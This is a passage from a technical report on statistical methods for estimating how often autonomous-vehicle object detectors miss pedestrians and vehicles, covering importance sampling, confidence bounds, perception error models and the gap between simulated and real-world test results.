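Importance sampling makes this correction scene by scene:

```
failure rate ≈ (1/N) × sum over all N scenes of I(x) × p(x) / q(x)
```

I(x) is 1 if the detector fails in scene x and 0 if it doesn't. The scene's probability is p(x) in real driving and q(x) in the test, and the ratio p(x)/q(x) is its weight. In the example, far, dark scenes have a weight of 0.02/0.25 = 0.08 and the others 0.98/0.75 = 1.307. The weighted misses add up to 150 × 0.08 + 30 × 1.307 = 51.2, and dividing by 1,000 gives 5.1 percent again. This assumes that the scenes within each group occur in their real proportions.

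Far, dark scenes produced 150 of the 180 misses in the search, but they account for only 1.2 percentage points of the estimated 5.1% failure rate. The standard error of that estimate is 0.7 points, the same as for 1,000 scenes drawn at random from real driving. The extra far, dark scenes did not make the overall estimate more precise, although they gave a much better estimate of the failure rate in such scenes than the 20 or so in a random sample would have. Importance sampling reduces the number of simulations needed only if the test concentrates on the scenes that cause most failures in real driving.

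The formula also needs q(x), which some searches don't have because they don't choose scenes at random. One example is a Gaussian-process search that always renders the scene with the lowest plausible score. In that case, the tester can use the search results to build a sampling distribution and draw new scenes from it with known probabilities. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* takes weights from the points its search sampled and divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N. This estimate approaches the true rate as the number of samples grows.

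### Where the weights break down

If the test never samples some of the conditions in which the detector fails, the estimated failure rate is too low, and the tester can't tell this from the results. Suppose 1 percent of real encounters take place under a bridge, where the detector misses 80 percent of pedestrians, and the simulated town has no bridge. The estimate then leaves out 0.8 percentage points of the real miss rate, no matter how many scenes the tester renders.

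Adaptive samplers can create such gaps themselves. In *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*, Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues (2025) estimated failure rates for three simulated systems, none of which used a camera. They ran two existing samplers with and without a normalizing flow, a neural network that converts a complicated distribution into a simple bell-shaped one and back. The samplers can explore the bell-shaped distribution more easily.

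| System | True failure rate | Error, ordinary samplers | Error, samplers with flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot | 0.72% | −92%, −91% | +46%, +50% |
| Cornering racecar | 0.62% | −96%, −95% | −4%, −5% |
| F-16 avoiding the ground | 0.43% | −100%, −100% | −61%, −66% |

The ordinary samplers' estimates left out almost all of the failure rate. The flow helped greatly, but it needed training data, which for the F-16 came from a million simulations. Counting the failures in those simulations would have given the rate with a standard error of about 1.5 percent of its value, so random sampling was the better method at failure rates this high.

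A few very large weights can also make an estimate unreliable. Suppose ordinary daytime scenes make up 30 percent of driving, but a search for hard scenes picks them only once in 1,000 draws. Each of these scenes then has a weight of 300. If the detector misses 4 percent of pedestrians in them, they should contribute 1.2 percentage points to the estimated miss rate. In a test of 1,000 scenes, they will usually contribute nothing, but a single miss will add 30 points.

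The third weakness is that often nobody has measured p(x). If far, dark encounters make up 10 percent of the total instead of 2, the rate in the first example is 9.6 percent. A company can estimate p(x) from vehicle logs, but it needs a different sensor or human labels to count the pedestrians, because the detector being tested will undercount them in the conditions where it misses them.

### Tests without a failure

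When a test finds no failures, the estimated rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no failure in N independent scenes is (1 − r)ᴺ. This drops to 5 percent when r is about 3/N, so the tester can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 3/N. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, call this the Rule of Three and consider it very accurate for large N.

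After 300 scenes without a miss, the miss rate could still be 1 percent. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes three million scenes without a miss. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) calculates that showing a perception system outperforms humans would take between 5 billion and 94 trillion frames, even if the system has redundant subsystems whose errors are almost uncorrelated.

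The rule applies only to the mix of scenes that the tester sampled, so 1,000 daytime scenes without a miss put no limit on the rate at night. It also assumes independent scenes, and frames from one drive are not independent. A detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame will probably miss the same pedestrian a tenth of a second later, because the image has hardly changed. For drives of equal length, a standard correction is:

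```
effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)
```

Here N is the number of frames, m is the number per drive, and ρ measures how alike the results within a drive are, usually from 0 (no more alike than results from different drives) to 1 (identical). *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) applies this correction to 176 rendered drone sequences, eight for each of 22 flight paths. With ρ at 0.68 for one measured quantity and 0.83 for another, the 176 sequences are equivalent to about 31 and 26 independent ones, respectively.

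If 100 drives of 300 frames each produce no misses, treating all 30,000 frames as independent gives an upper bound of 0.01 percent on the miss rate per frame. If ρ, the correlation between frames in the same drive, is 0.5, the frames are worth only 199 independent ones and the bound rises to 1.5 percent. However, the tester can't estimate ρ from a test without misses, because every result is the same. Counting drives instead of frames is safer, and supports the conclusion that fewer than 3 percent of drives contain a miss.

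If the test finds some misses, the tester can get an error margin by resampling whole drives. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) does this with 6,019 frames from 150 recorded scenes of about 20 seconds. Each of 2,000 resamples draws 150 scenes with replacement and keeps all their frames, and the error margin spans the middle 95 percent of the results. In a simulator, the tester can largely avoid correlation between frames by drawing each scene separately and using one image from it.

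### A perception error model in a braking test

Missing an object in a single frame seldom causes a crash, so estimating a crash rate takes many more simulations than estimating a miss rate. Replacing the detector with a perception error model reduces the computation each simulation needs. This statistical model takes the true objects and returns what the detector would probably have reported, including its errors, so no image has to be rendered.

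In *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022) modelled when the detector YOLOv3 misses obstacles. They ran the detector on KITTI's street photographs and recorded whether it found each of 37,498 labelled obstacles. They then trained a small neural network on these results to predict the chance of detection from an obstacle's type, position, rotation and degree of occlusion. Because the errors came from real photographs, the test did not depend on how realistic the CARLA simulator's images are.

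The researchers put this model into a simulated car in CARLA. The car follows another at 70 km/h, starting 15 m behind, and brakes hard if the model reports an obstacle within 10 m. The car in front brakes suddenly. A gap below 2 m counts as a crash. Each run has 100 steps of 0.05 seconds. The table shows the crashes and the estimated crash probability when detections followed the error model, a fixed 50 percent chance, or a learned sampler.

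| Detections drawn from | Crashes | Estimated crash probability |
|---|---|---|
| Error model | 0 of 10,000 | 0 |
| 50% chance at every step | 77 of 100 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| 50% chance at every step | 748 of 1,000 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Learned sampler | 52 of 100 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The 50 percent sampler produced the most crashes and by far the worst estimates. A run's weight is the product of the weights of its 100 steps. Suppose the error model misses the front car 2 percent of the time. Each miss then multiplies the weight by 0.02/0.5 = 0.04, and each detection multiplies it by 0.98/0.5 = 1.96. A typical run has 50 misses and a weight of about 10⁻⁵⁵. A crash with only ten misses, all at the decisive moment, would have a weight of more than a trillion, but the sampler will almost never draw one, so its estimate is far too low. The estimate rose 18,000-fold with ten times as many runs.

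The learned sampler depends on the vehicle's state, here the distance to the car in front. While the gap is safe, it simulates a detection 98 to 99.9 percent of the time, as the error model does. It gradually lowers that probability as the gap shrinks toward a distance at which a miss could cause a crash. Innes and Ramamoorthy trained the sampler in ten rounds of 100 simulations, using the most dangerous runs from each round, and then ran another 100 simulations to estimate the failure rate.

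The result, 5 × 10⁻¹⁵, has a standard error of 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁵, and no one could run enough ordinary simulations to check it. A larger problem is that the error model treats misses in different frames as independent. In the paper's own example, a detector with 99 percent accuracy causes a crash only if it misses an obstacle in 20 frames in a row, which under this model has a probability of 0.01²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰. If each miss is followed by another 90 percent of the time, the probability is instead 0.01 × 0.9¹⁹, or about 1 in 740. The tiny crash probability therefore depends on the independence assumption, and the real detector's could be many orders of magnitude higher.

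The model is also only moderately good at predicting individual misses. Its prediction error (cross-entropy) was 0.226, compared with 0.260 for always guessing the average detection rate. KITTI has no labels for time of day or weather, so the model can't represent a detector that fails at dusk, as Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge.

### Error models with memory

Other error models allow misses to persist. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) switches an object between "detected" and "missed" using a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends on the current one. The tester sets the share of time in each state and the average time before a switch, so two models with the same miss rate can have runs of misses of very different lengths.

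In *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) estimated such chains from recorded drives in nuScenes. They fitted a separate chain for each zone around the car, 10 m deep and 30 degrees wide, and for each of four levels of visibility. They also modelled errors in the reported position. In a simulated test with a jaywalking pedestrian, a car driven by the Apollo software came within 1 m of the pedestrian in 99.2 percent of 500 runs with the camera's error model, and in none with the lidar's. The two models detected the pedestrian about equally often, but the camera model put the pedestrian in the wrong place, so modelling only misses would not have revealed the danger.

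Piazzoni and colleagues note that fully validating a model built from real data would require physical tests to check that the car behaves the same with the model as with the real detector.

### Samplers that depend on the state

In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) tested a similar sampler on problems where they could check the answer. In one, a car approaches a pedestrian at a crossing. At each of 100 time steps, the sampler draws the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's estimate of the pedestrian's position and speed. These draws depend on the current state, so the sampler can delay errors until they matter.

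Ten million random runs gave a reference rate of 5.9 collisions per 100,000. With 50,000 runs, the state-dependent sampler's estimate was off by 9 percent on average. Random runs were off by 28 percent, which is unsurprising because 50,000 of them contain only about three collisions. A cross-entropy sampler that ignored the state was off by 22 percent and tended to underestimate the rate. The simulation used no camera images, and the researchers assumed the distribution of perception errors instead of measuring it for a detector.

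### Combining cheap and costly simulations

A tester may have two simulators, one accurate and slow, the other fast and rough. In *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling*, Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues (2024) combined two such tests of a planner at Waymo, the robotaxi company. Their exposure distribution was a set of 44,911 recorded stretches of driving, all weighted equally. The slow test simulated each stretch 32 times and scored it by how close the car came to a collision. The fast test used only five of those 32 simulations. The researchers set the pass mark so that 1 percent of the stretches failed.

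One Gaussian process predicts each stretch's score on the slow test, and a second models the difference between the fast and slow scores. A fast result therefore changes the prediction but leaves more uncertainty than a slow one would. The method calculates each stretch's probability of failing, p, and measures uncertainty as the average of p × (1 − p). It then chooses the test with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty per unit of computing time. ALONSO uses the same measure of uncertainty to map weather boundaries but does not account for computing time. Suppose a slow test would reduce the uncertainty by 1 unit and a fast test, which takes 5/32 as long, would reduce it by 0.3. The method chooses the fast test because 0.3 / (5/32) is about 1.9, compared with 1 for the slow test.

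The researchers used the equivalent of 50 resource-intensive tests for this search. They then randomly selected about 2,250 stretches for such tests, favoring those with a high p, and weighted the results.

| Method | Share of failing stretches found | Standard error, relative to the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap and costly tests | 51% | 9% |
| Costly tests only | 39% | 10% |
| Random | 5% | 37% |

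Adding the low-compute test helped find more failures but hardly improved the estimate of the failure rate. The random baseline also looks worse than it should, because the researchers drew its 2,250 stretches according to random scores, which adds unnecessary variation to the weights. Drawing them with equal probability should give a relative standard error of about 21 percent.

The final weighting makes the estimate right on average even if the Gaussian process is wrong. But a failing stretch that the model predicts is safe has a tiny chance of being selected and a huge weight if selected, so a single estimate can still be far off. A tester of an object detector could try the same approach with a perception error model as the fast test and full rendering as the slow one.

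### A test of a commercial truck planner

Warner, Eddy and colleagues applied two search methods to a commercial planner for autonomous trucks in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (July 2026), a study involving Stanford University and the trucking company Torc Robotics. As the nearest vehicle cut in ahead of the truck, the simulation perturbed the planner's inputs by shifting that vehicle's perceived position at each time step. It rendered no camera images.

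In 2,000 random runs there were no collisions. Adaptive stress testing, which trains a program to choose harmful but likely errors, caused a collision in 94.6 percent of 300 runs. A diffusion model caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, but its errors were much more probable under the assumed noise. Neither figure is the collision rate under that noise, and the researchers did not convert the results into one. By the Rule of Three, the random runs put the collision rate for this manoeuvre and noise below 0.15 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

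The noise is an assumption. Its standard deviation along the road is 1 m plus 2 percent of the distance, which Warner and colleagues treat as an upper limit on the errors of an acceptable sensor. They argue that a truck with a better sensor should be at least as safe. However, the noise is centred on the true position and drawn afresh at each simulation step, so its errors tend to cancel out. A camera that consistently places vehicles 1 m too far to the left could be more dangerous, even without any large errors. The nearest vehicle also never disappears from the truck's view in this test, so the results contain no information about missed detections.

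### Rates per condition

A tester who doesn't know the exposure distribution can still report a rate for each condition. In the first example, the detector missed 60 percent of pedestrians in far, dark scenes (95 percent interval: 54 to 66) and 4 percent in the others (3 to 6). Anyone who later learns how common far, dark encounters are can calculate the overall rate:

| Share of encounters that are far and dark | Overall miss rate |
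|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4.3% |
| 2% | 5.1% |
| 10% | 9.6% |
| 25% | 18% |

Each rate needs its own interval, because some conditions will have few scenes. Salay and colleagues measured a miss rate of 5.2 percent in 1,479 ordinary KITTI frames and 4.5 percent in 67 crowded ones. With so few crowded frames, the upper 99 percent bound on their miss rate is 11.0 percent, compared with 6.7 percent for the ordinary frames, so these results don't show that crowded frames are easier.

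In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) show how to build such intervals for different distances. They drove a simulated car towards a parked Toyota Prius in CARLA 500 times, which gave 181,000 images for the detector YOLO11, and calculated the detection rate for each distance band. With many bands, some of the 95 percent intervals will miss the true rate by chance. To be 95 percent confident in all 42 intervals at once, the tester has to allow each one an error probability of only 0.05/42, or 0.12 percent, which makes the intervals wider. The researchers then widened each interval again by the apparent change in detection rate between the near and far ends of its band.

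They used these intervals to predict how often the car would stop in time, and compared the predictions with 500 separate braking runs, of which 330 ended in a crash. The predicted ranges contained the measured result for every band width they tried, while predictions from the detection rates without intervals never did.

The method still treats every frame as independent. Each 5 m band has about 4,300 images, but they come from the same 500 approaches to the same car. For a detection rate near 50 percent, the first interval would be about ±2.5 points if all the images were independent and ±7 points if each approach counted once. Testers who report rates per condition should therefore give the number of separate drives or scenes used for each rate as well as the number of images. Piazzoni and colleagues also recommend separate results for each level of occlusion.

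## Whether a miss in simulation predicts a miss on the road

A miss rate from a simulator is measured on rendered pedestrians, and a detector may respond differently to real ones. The reality gap is the difference between a system's behaviour in simulation and on the road. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this gap can mislead testers. A simulator gives false confidence if it is easier than the road and hides real failures, and a false alarm if it produces a failure that doesn't recur in reality.

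Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and the road. About three quarters try to reduce it, mostly by making traffic situations, road users or sensor data more realistic. Only 61 measure more than one type of outcome, such as both perception quality and driving safety. A study that measures only how closely its images resemble photographs doesn't show whether the detector would miss the same pedestrians on the road.

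### Matching averages, rankings and individual misses

A simulation can match the road in three ways, and each needs a different test:

- **Averages:** the detector gets about the same score on simulated and real images. The two sets of images need not show the same streets.
- **Rankings:** the conditions that are hardest in simulation are also hardest on the road. The tester scores several conditions in both and compares their order.
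- **Individual misses:** the detector misses the same pedestrian in the same scene. This requires matched pairs of images with the same positions, light and camera.

Matching individual misses is the strictest test. If every miss matches, the averages and rankings match too, but they can also match when the individual misses don't. Suppose a detector misses 10 pedestrians in 100 simulated scenes and 10 in the 100 matching real ones. The averages agree, but if the two sets of misses were unrelated, the detector would on average miss only one pedestrian in both.

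Counting how often the two results agree is not enough either, because most scenes are easy. *SimFusion* compares detailed driving simulators with faster ones that simplify the sensors or the physics. For one of two driving systems, the simulators gave the same verdict in 78.5 percent of scenarios. The published rates imply these numbers per 1,000 scenarios:

| | Fails in detailed simulator | Passes in detailed simulator |
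|---|---|---|
| Fails in fast simulator | 17 | 165 |
| Passes in fast simulator | 50 | 768 |

Only 17 of the 67 failures also occurred in the fast simulator, and about 12 would have coincided by chance. For the other system, the overlap was smaller than expected by chance. These shares are rough, because only about ten of the 592 scenarios failed in both simulators. The paper is inconsistent about which simulator reported more failures, but this doesn't change the number they shared. The comparison doesn't include real roads, but it shows that two simulators can have 78.5 percent agreement while sharing few more failures than expected by chance.

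A fair test of individual misses also needs a baseline for how much the detector's results vary between nearly identical real photographs. Two photographs of the same street taken a second apart can give different results if the pedestrian is barely detectable, so no simulator can match every miss. The two real drives in the NIST study, in which a person partly hid the stop sign, show that similar failures occur on the road, but not that a particular simulated failure recurs there.

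### KITTI and its rendered copy

Virtual KITTI 2 is a rendered copy of five drives from KITTI, with one rendered image for each photograph. Fokkinga, te Hofsté and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, used it to test a small and a large version of the detector YOLOv8 in *The validation of simulation for testing deep learning-based object recognition*. They counted a vehicle as found if a box of the right class had an IoU of at least 0.25 with the true box. The table shows the results for the large version, with miss rates calculated from the published counts.

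| Drive | Average precision, real / rendered | Labelled vehicles, real / rendered | Vehicles missed, real / rendered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded city street | 0.75 / 0.63 | 2,898 / 5,327 | 12% / 32% |
| Urban road and busy intersection | 0.50 / 0.50 | 1,226 / 1,417 | 33% / 33% |
| Intersection, camera mostly still | 0.63 / 0.66 | 762 / 747 | 21% / 20% |
| Forest road | 0.86 / 0.88 | 1,413 / 1,413 | 8% / 6% |
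| Motorway | 0.65 / 0.60 | 6,404 / 8,535 | 21% / 33% |

In three drives, the miss rates on the photographs and the rendered copy differ by no more than two percentage points. The two large differences occur where the copy has far more labelled vehicles. The people who labelled KITTI left out many partly hidden cars, while the simulator listed them automatically. On the crowded city street, the copy has 2,429 more labelled vehicles and the detector misses 1,336 more, so the extra labels could account for the whole difference or conceal a real one. Fokkinga and colleagues removed boxes less than 15 pixels wide or high from the simulator's list, but this didn't remove large cars hidden behind others.

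The rankings from photographs and renderings partly agree. For both versions of YOLOv8, the forest road was easiest and the busy intersection hardest in both. But the intersection with the mostly still camera came fourth in the photographs and second in the renderings. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones, is 0.7. With only five drives, a correlation that high could be due to chance.

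Fokkinga and colleagues also tested whether average scores on the real and rendered images differed by more than chance would explain. When they treated the two sets of images as unrelated, they found a significant difference in five of ten cases (five drives, each with two detectors). When they compared each photograph with its rendered copy, they found a significant difference in eight of the ten. Pairing removes variation between easy and hard images, so it reveals smaller differences. However, both tests treat successive video frames as independent, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

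Even the paired test compares average scores, which can be equal if the detector misses the left car in a photograph and the right car in its simulated copy. The researchers don't report how many vehicles the detector missed in both. Counting them would also require more exact copies. One rendering of the forest road shows three cars where the photograph shows at least five, and the virtual camera seems to point slightly higher than the real one.

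Fokkinga and colleagues describe a similar comparison of rankings, in which Sun and colleagues tested detectors on a simulated dataset called SHIFT and on real American street scenes. Changes in weather and light lowered the scores in similar ways on both, but the detectors did best in clear weather in the simulation and under overcast skies in the real images.

### Why simulated nights can be too easy or too hard

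Fokkinga and colleagues also rebuilt a road junction in Eindhoven in the game engine Unity, using aerial photographs and public 3D models of the buildings. They placed cars and trucks at random along the lanes. For the night scenes, they added street lamps, headlights, motion blur and a glow around bright lights. They then compared 1,000 simulated images per condition with 60 labelled video frames from the real junction. The large version of YOLOv8 missed these shares of the vehicles:

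| Condition | Real junction | Simulated junction |
|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 18% | 20% |
| Day, rain | 16% | 20% |
| Night, dry | 22% | 37% |
| Night, rain | 35% | 33% |

The real and simulated miss rates are close in daytime, but the simulation exaggerates the effect of darkness. A dry night adds 4 percentage points to the real miss rate and 17 to the simulated one. The real miss rate at the junction is highest on a rainy night, but in the simulation rain slightly lowers the miss rate at night. A team that relied on the simulation would work on darkness and ignore rain.

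The 60 real frames for each condition come from one 15-minute video, so they contain many repeated views of the same vehicles. The people who labelled the night frames may also have overlooked dark, distant cars, which would make the real miss rate look too low. Trucks were more common in the simulation, and the detector often missed them or misclassified them as cars. Restricting the comparison to cars brought the scores closer together, but most still differed significantly.

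A renderer has to reproduce several properties of a camera at night, and the likely error depends on what it leaves out:

| What the simulation gets wrong | Simulated image | Likely effect on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| No sensor noise | Too clean | Too low |
| No motion or lens blur | Edges too sharp | Too low |
| No automatic exposure | Often too dark | Too high |
| No headlights | Pedestrian too dark | Too high |
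| Headlights that shine too far or too evenly | Pedestrian too bright | Too low |

Suppose a digital image stores a road as brightness 100 and a pedestrian's coat as 95, on a scale from 0 to 255. If a simulator imitates night by dividing every value by 20, the road becomes 5 and the coat becomes 4.75, which rounds to 5. The coat disappears, and the detector misses a pedestrian whom a real camera might still show, because the camera would lengthen its exposure and amplify the signal. If the simulator brightens the image before rounding but adds no noise, the coat keeps a clean outline, and the detector may find a pedestrian who would be lost in the noise of a real photograph.

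*Worsening Perception* found signs of both errors. The researchers laid out a small racing circuit with traffic cones, built a copy in a simulator, and ran a detector trained on real photographs. Its mean average precision was 0.79 on real images in good light and 0.72 in the simulator. They then darkened both sets of images artificially. At the same setting, the detector scored about 0.07 lower on the simulated images. The gap was roughly the same in good light, so the darkening explains little of it.

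But at very low light, the simulated cones kept sharper edges than the real ones. The researchers attribute this to blur and the direction of the light in the real scenes, and note that they did not model a camera's automatic adjustment to darkness. Sharp edges make objects easier to detect, so this error alone makes the simulated miss rate too low. In the study's overall scores, the simulator's other shortcomings outweighed it.

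The researchers propose darkening the simulated images until the detector scores the same on them as on real evening photographs. For example, removing 78 percent of the brightness lowered the score to 0.273, the score on real photographs at sunset. Because the darkening is chosen to make the average scores match, the match is no evidence that the detector misses the same cones in both. The method also tells us little about performance after dark, because the real score fell to 0.04 at dusk and 0.01 at night, and almost any sufficiently dark image would match that.

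Darkening photographs, as Li and colleagues did for ALONSO, keeps the real textures but doesn't add headlights or remove shadows cast by the sun. A more direct check is to photograph a mannequin at night at several measured distances, then render the same scenes with the camera's measured noise and exposure. If the detector starts missing the mannequin at 45 m in the photographs but at 70 m in the renderings, the simulator overstates the distance at which the detector works.

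### How renderers draw distant pedestrians

Distant pedestrians cover so few pixels that small rendering errors matter. An arm 8 cm wide at 150 m is 0.6 pixels wide in the camera from the earlier examples, which has a focal length of 1,142 pixels. A real pixel collects light from its whole area, and the arm covers at most about 60 percent of that area, so it appears faint. A simple renderer samples the colour at one point in each pixel, so the arm appears at full contrast if the point falls on it and vanishes otherwise. This error, called aliasing, makes thin shapes flicker as the car moves and can cause or prevent a miss in any single frame.

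Loss of detail can also add or remove misses. To save time, game engines often replace distant objects with simpler models and smoother textures. A simplified pedestrian may look less like a person and so be missed more often, but a simplified hedge or shop front behind the pedestrian makes the outline easier to detect.

Lens blur has a clearer effect. Like motion blur, it matters most for distant pedestrians, because they cover few pixels and the blur mixes much of that area with the background. A detector will therefore usually miss fewer distant pedestrians in a simulator without lens blur than on the road. However, some engines smooth flickering edges by blending successive frames, which can smear a small moving person more than a lens would.

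The tester can reduce these errors by rendering at four times the resolution in each direction and averaging each 4-by-4 block of pixels into one, which roughly imitates how a real pixel collects light. The tester can then apply the measured blur of the vehicle's lens and switch off the simplified models of distant objects. These steps take more computing time, so it makes sense to try them first on scenes near the distance where the detector begins to fail.

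Fokkinga and colleagues did not separate these effects, but their results suggest that distance needs its own check. They used a vehicle's position in the image as a stand-in for its distance from the camera. At the junction in dry daylight, a curve based on this position explained 27 percent of the variation in YOLOv8's confidence in the real images, but only 4 percent in the simulated ones. The simulated vehicles had a different mix of distances, and the curve fitted poorly, so rendering may not be the only reason for the gap. The comparison needs no labels, so it is useful as a warning, but it leaves out every vehicle the detector missed.

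### Test images from diffusion models

Diffusion models can produce more photorealistic images than game engines can. In *Identifying Systematic Errors in Object Detectors with the SCROD Pipeline*, Boreiko, Hein and Metzen first tried to control such a model with text alone. When they asked for a blue car turned by 50 degrees on a grey background, the car's angle was unreliable, and the model sometimes swapped the colours of the car and the background.

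SCROD therefore builds each image in stages. It cuts a car out of a photograph, changes its colour, rotates it with a model that predicts new views, and sets its size and position. Another model then generates a background around it. An image takes about 50 seconds on a powerful graphics processor, much longer than a typical driving simulator takes to render a frame.

The researchers found errors that depended on small details. In one test, the detector FCOS labelled a purple SUV on a foggy beach as a bus in all 16 versions of the background. When the car was about twice as large, FCOS labelled it correctly in 13 of the 16 versions. In another test, FCOS labelled a purple coupé as a suitcase in all 16 versions, but turning the car by 10 degrees corrected the label in every version.

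Boreiko and colleagues argue that the generated images did not cause such errors, because most occurred with only one detector. This supports their view that the images show recognisable cars. But an artefact can cause an error in one detector and not another, so FCOS might not make the same mistake with a real purple car. Errors that disappear after a 10-degree turn are less serious for a moving vehicle, because its view of other cars keeps changing.

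In *Identifying Rare Failure Modes in Autonomous Vehicle Perception Systems*, a study from the US research organisation MITRE, Zarei, Jutras and colleagues (2025) started with a photograph of a car and used a diffusion model to generate fog, snow, glare or night around it, leaving the car itself unchanged. At each generation step, they adjusted the image in the direction that made the detector's errors worse.

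The detector failed on 6.58 percent of the generated images. These failures include invented objects and wrong labels as well as misses, so the miss rate may be lower. The researchers report image statistics for 76 generated car images, and five failures in 76 would give 6.58 percent. If that is the basis, the 95 percent interval runs from about 2 to 15 percent. The method deliberately steers towards failures, so the figure isn't a failure rate for real weather. The researchers don't report the rate without steering, so it's unclear how much the steering helped.

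The failures persisted when the researchers changed the car's colour or the season, or turned the image into a short generated video. They are therefore less likely to come from a quirk of one image, but all of these tests use generated pictures, and some images contained uneven road markings or unnatural text. Leaving the car untouched also causes a problem in night scenes, because a car photographed by day keeps its daytime brightness and reflections.

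Generated images also lack exact ground truth, which helps make simulators useful for finding misses. Boreiko and colleagues found that an ordinary painting model often continued the car beyond its original outline, so the ground-truth box no longer fitted. They trained a new model on 19,721 images to reduce this. A model can also paint extra cars into the background, and these have no ground-truth boxes. Someone then has to label the images by hand, or use a second detector that may make the same mistakes as the first.

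A simulator also lets the tester change one parameter at a time, such as lowering the sun by 10 degrees without changing anything else. Changing "morning" to "night" in an image generator's text prompt can also change the road, the buildings and the weather. Even in SCROD, shrinking a car isn't the same as moving it farther away, because distance also changes the haze and the angle from which the camera sees the car. A miss in such an image can suggest a cause, but the tester needs a simulator or a real test to isolate it.

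### Rebuilding a recorded street

Another approach starts from a real drive. In *Cam2Sim*, Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2026) recorded a 450 m residential street in Munich and rebuilt its road layout and parked cars in CARLA. They then used Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many soft, coloured blobs fitted to photographs. The blobs can be drawn from new viewpoints, so the simulated car's camera gets images close to the real street as the car moves.

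They tested a neural network that steers directly from camera images, at 20 km/h, with three runs in each setting:

| Camera images | Failed runs | Share of route completed |
|---|---|---|
| Real street | 0 of 3 | 100% |
| Ordinary CARLA images | 3 of 3 | 20 to 23% |
| Gaussian splatting | 0 of 3 | 100% |

The ordinary CARLA images caused a false alarm in every run, which is striking even with so few runs. But the reconstruction didn't reproduce the real driving exactly, and a pass or fail result can match even if the car behaves differently. The reconstructed car was outside the corridor of the real drives for 67 percent of its route, by about half a metre on average over that part.

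The study did not test an object detector, and its reconstruction has weaknesses that would affect such a test. Car areas in the rebuilt CARLA scene overlapped those in the recording with an average IoU of only 0.58, compared with 0.85 for the road. If a tester took the true boxes from CARLA and the images from the splatting model, a good detection could count as a miss because CARLA's box was in the wrong place. The method also rebuilds only parked cars, not pedestrians. Because the blobs' colors include the lighting of the original recording, moving the sun would require a further model of how each surface reflects light.

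### Using a few real tests to correct many simulated ones

Testers can also learn where to trust an imperfect simulator. SimFusion uses a fast simulator only where a classifier trained on a few hundred paired runs predicts that a detailed simulator would give the same result. In the same computing time, it found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as the detailed simulator alone. However, when the researchers rechecked a sample of scenarios that had passed in the fast simulator, 20 percent failed in the detailed one for one task and 16 percent for another. Also, if both simulators draw headlights wrongly, matching results don't show how a detector would perform on a real road at night.

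A method from August 2026 uses the real system as the reference. Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, treat simulator results as biased hints. They train a model on a small number of real tests to predict how badly the real system will do in a new scene. They then adjust its prediction using simulated results for similar scenes:

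```
estimate = average of (r − β × s) over n scenes
           + β × average of s over k other scenes

β = k / (n + k) × covariance(r, s) / variance(s)
```

Here r is the predicted real failure score, s is the simulated one, and higher scores are worse. Suppose r averages 0.40 and s averages 0.50 over n = 4 scenes similar to the candidate, while s averages 0.70 over k = 12 other similar scenes. The four scenes therefore seem easier than the other twelve. If β is 0.6, the estimate becomes 0.40 + 0.6 × (0.70 − 0.50) = 0.52. With a failure threshold of 0.5, the candidate now counts as a likely failure. If simulated and real scores are unrelated, the covariance and β are zero, and the estimate is just the average of r.

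To choose the next real tests, the method picks scenes unlike those already tested. It keeps those with an estimate above the threshold, groups them and tests one scene from each group. It then retrains the model with the new results.

Parashar and colleagues tested whether simulated failures predict real ones, using KITTI and its rendered copy. They scored the detector on how well it covered the true vehicles. The correlation between simulated scores and predicted real scores was about 0.5. With the simulator, 24 percent of the chosen photographs were real failures, compared with 14 percent without it. The model's recall of real failures rose from 0.18 to 0.49, so it still missed more than half of them, even with a matched copy of every scene.

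In the ideal case, the adjustment reduces the variance of the estimate by the fraction ρ² × k/(n + k), where ρ is the correlation. With the numbers above, the reduction is 19 percent for a correlation of 0.5 and less than 2 percent for 0.15. In a test of a driving planner, the correlation was about 0.15. The method found failures in 35 percent of tests without the proxy results and 32 percent with them, although the failures found without them were less varied.

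The adjustment also can't correct a systematic error in the model, because r is the model's prediction, not a measurement. The KITTI experiment used photographs that people had already labelled, so a "real test" took almost no effort. The only physical tests were on a four-legged robot. In 30 tests, about 60 percent of the chosen commands caused failures, compared with 50 percent for the method by Sinha and colleagues described earlier. The experiment had only two repetitions.

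### Reflective clothing and other missing parameters

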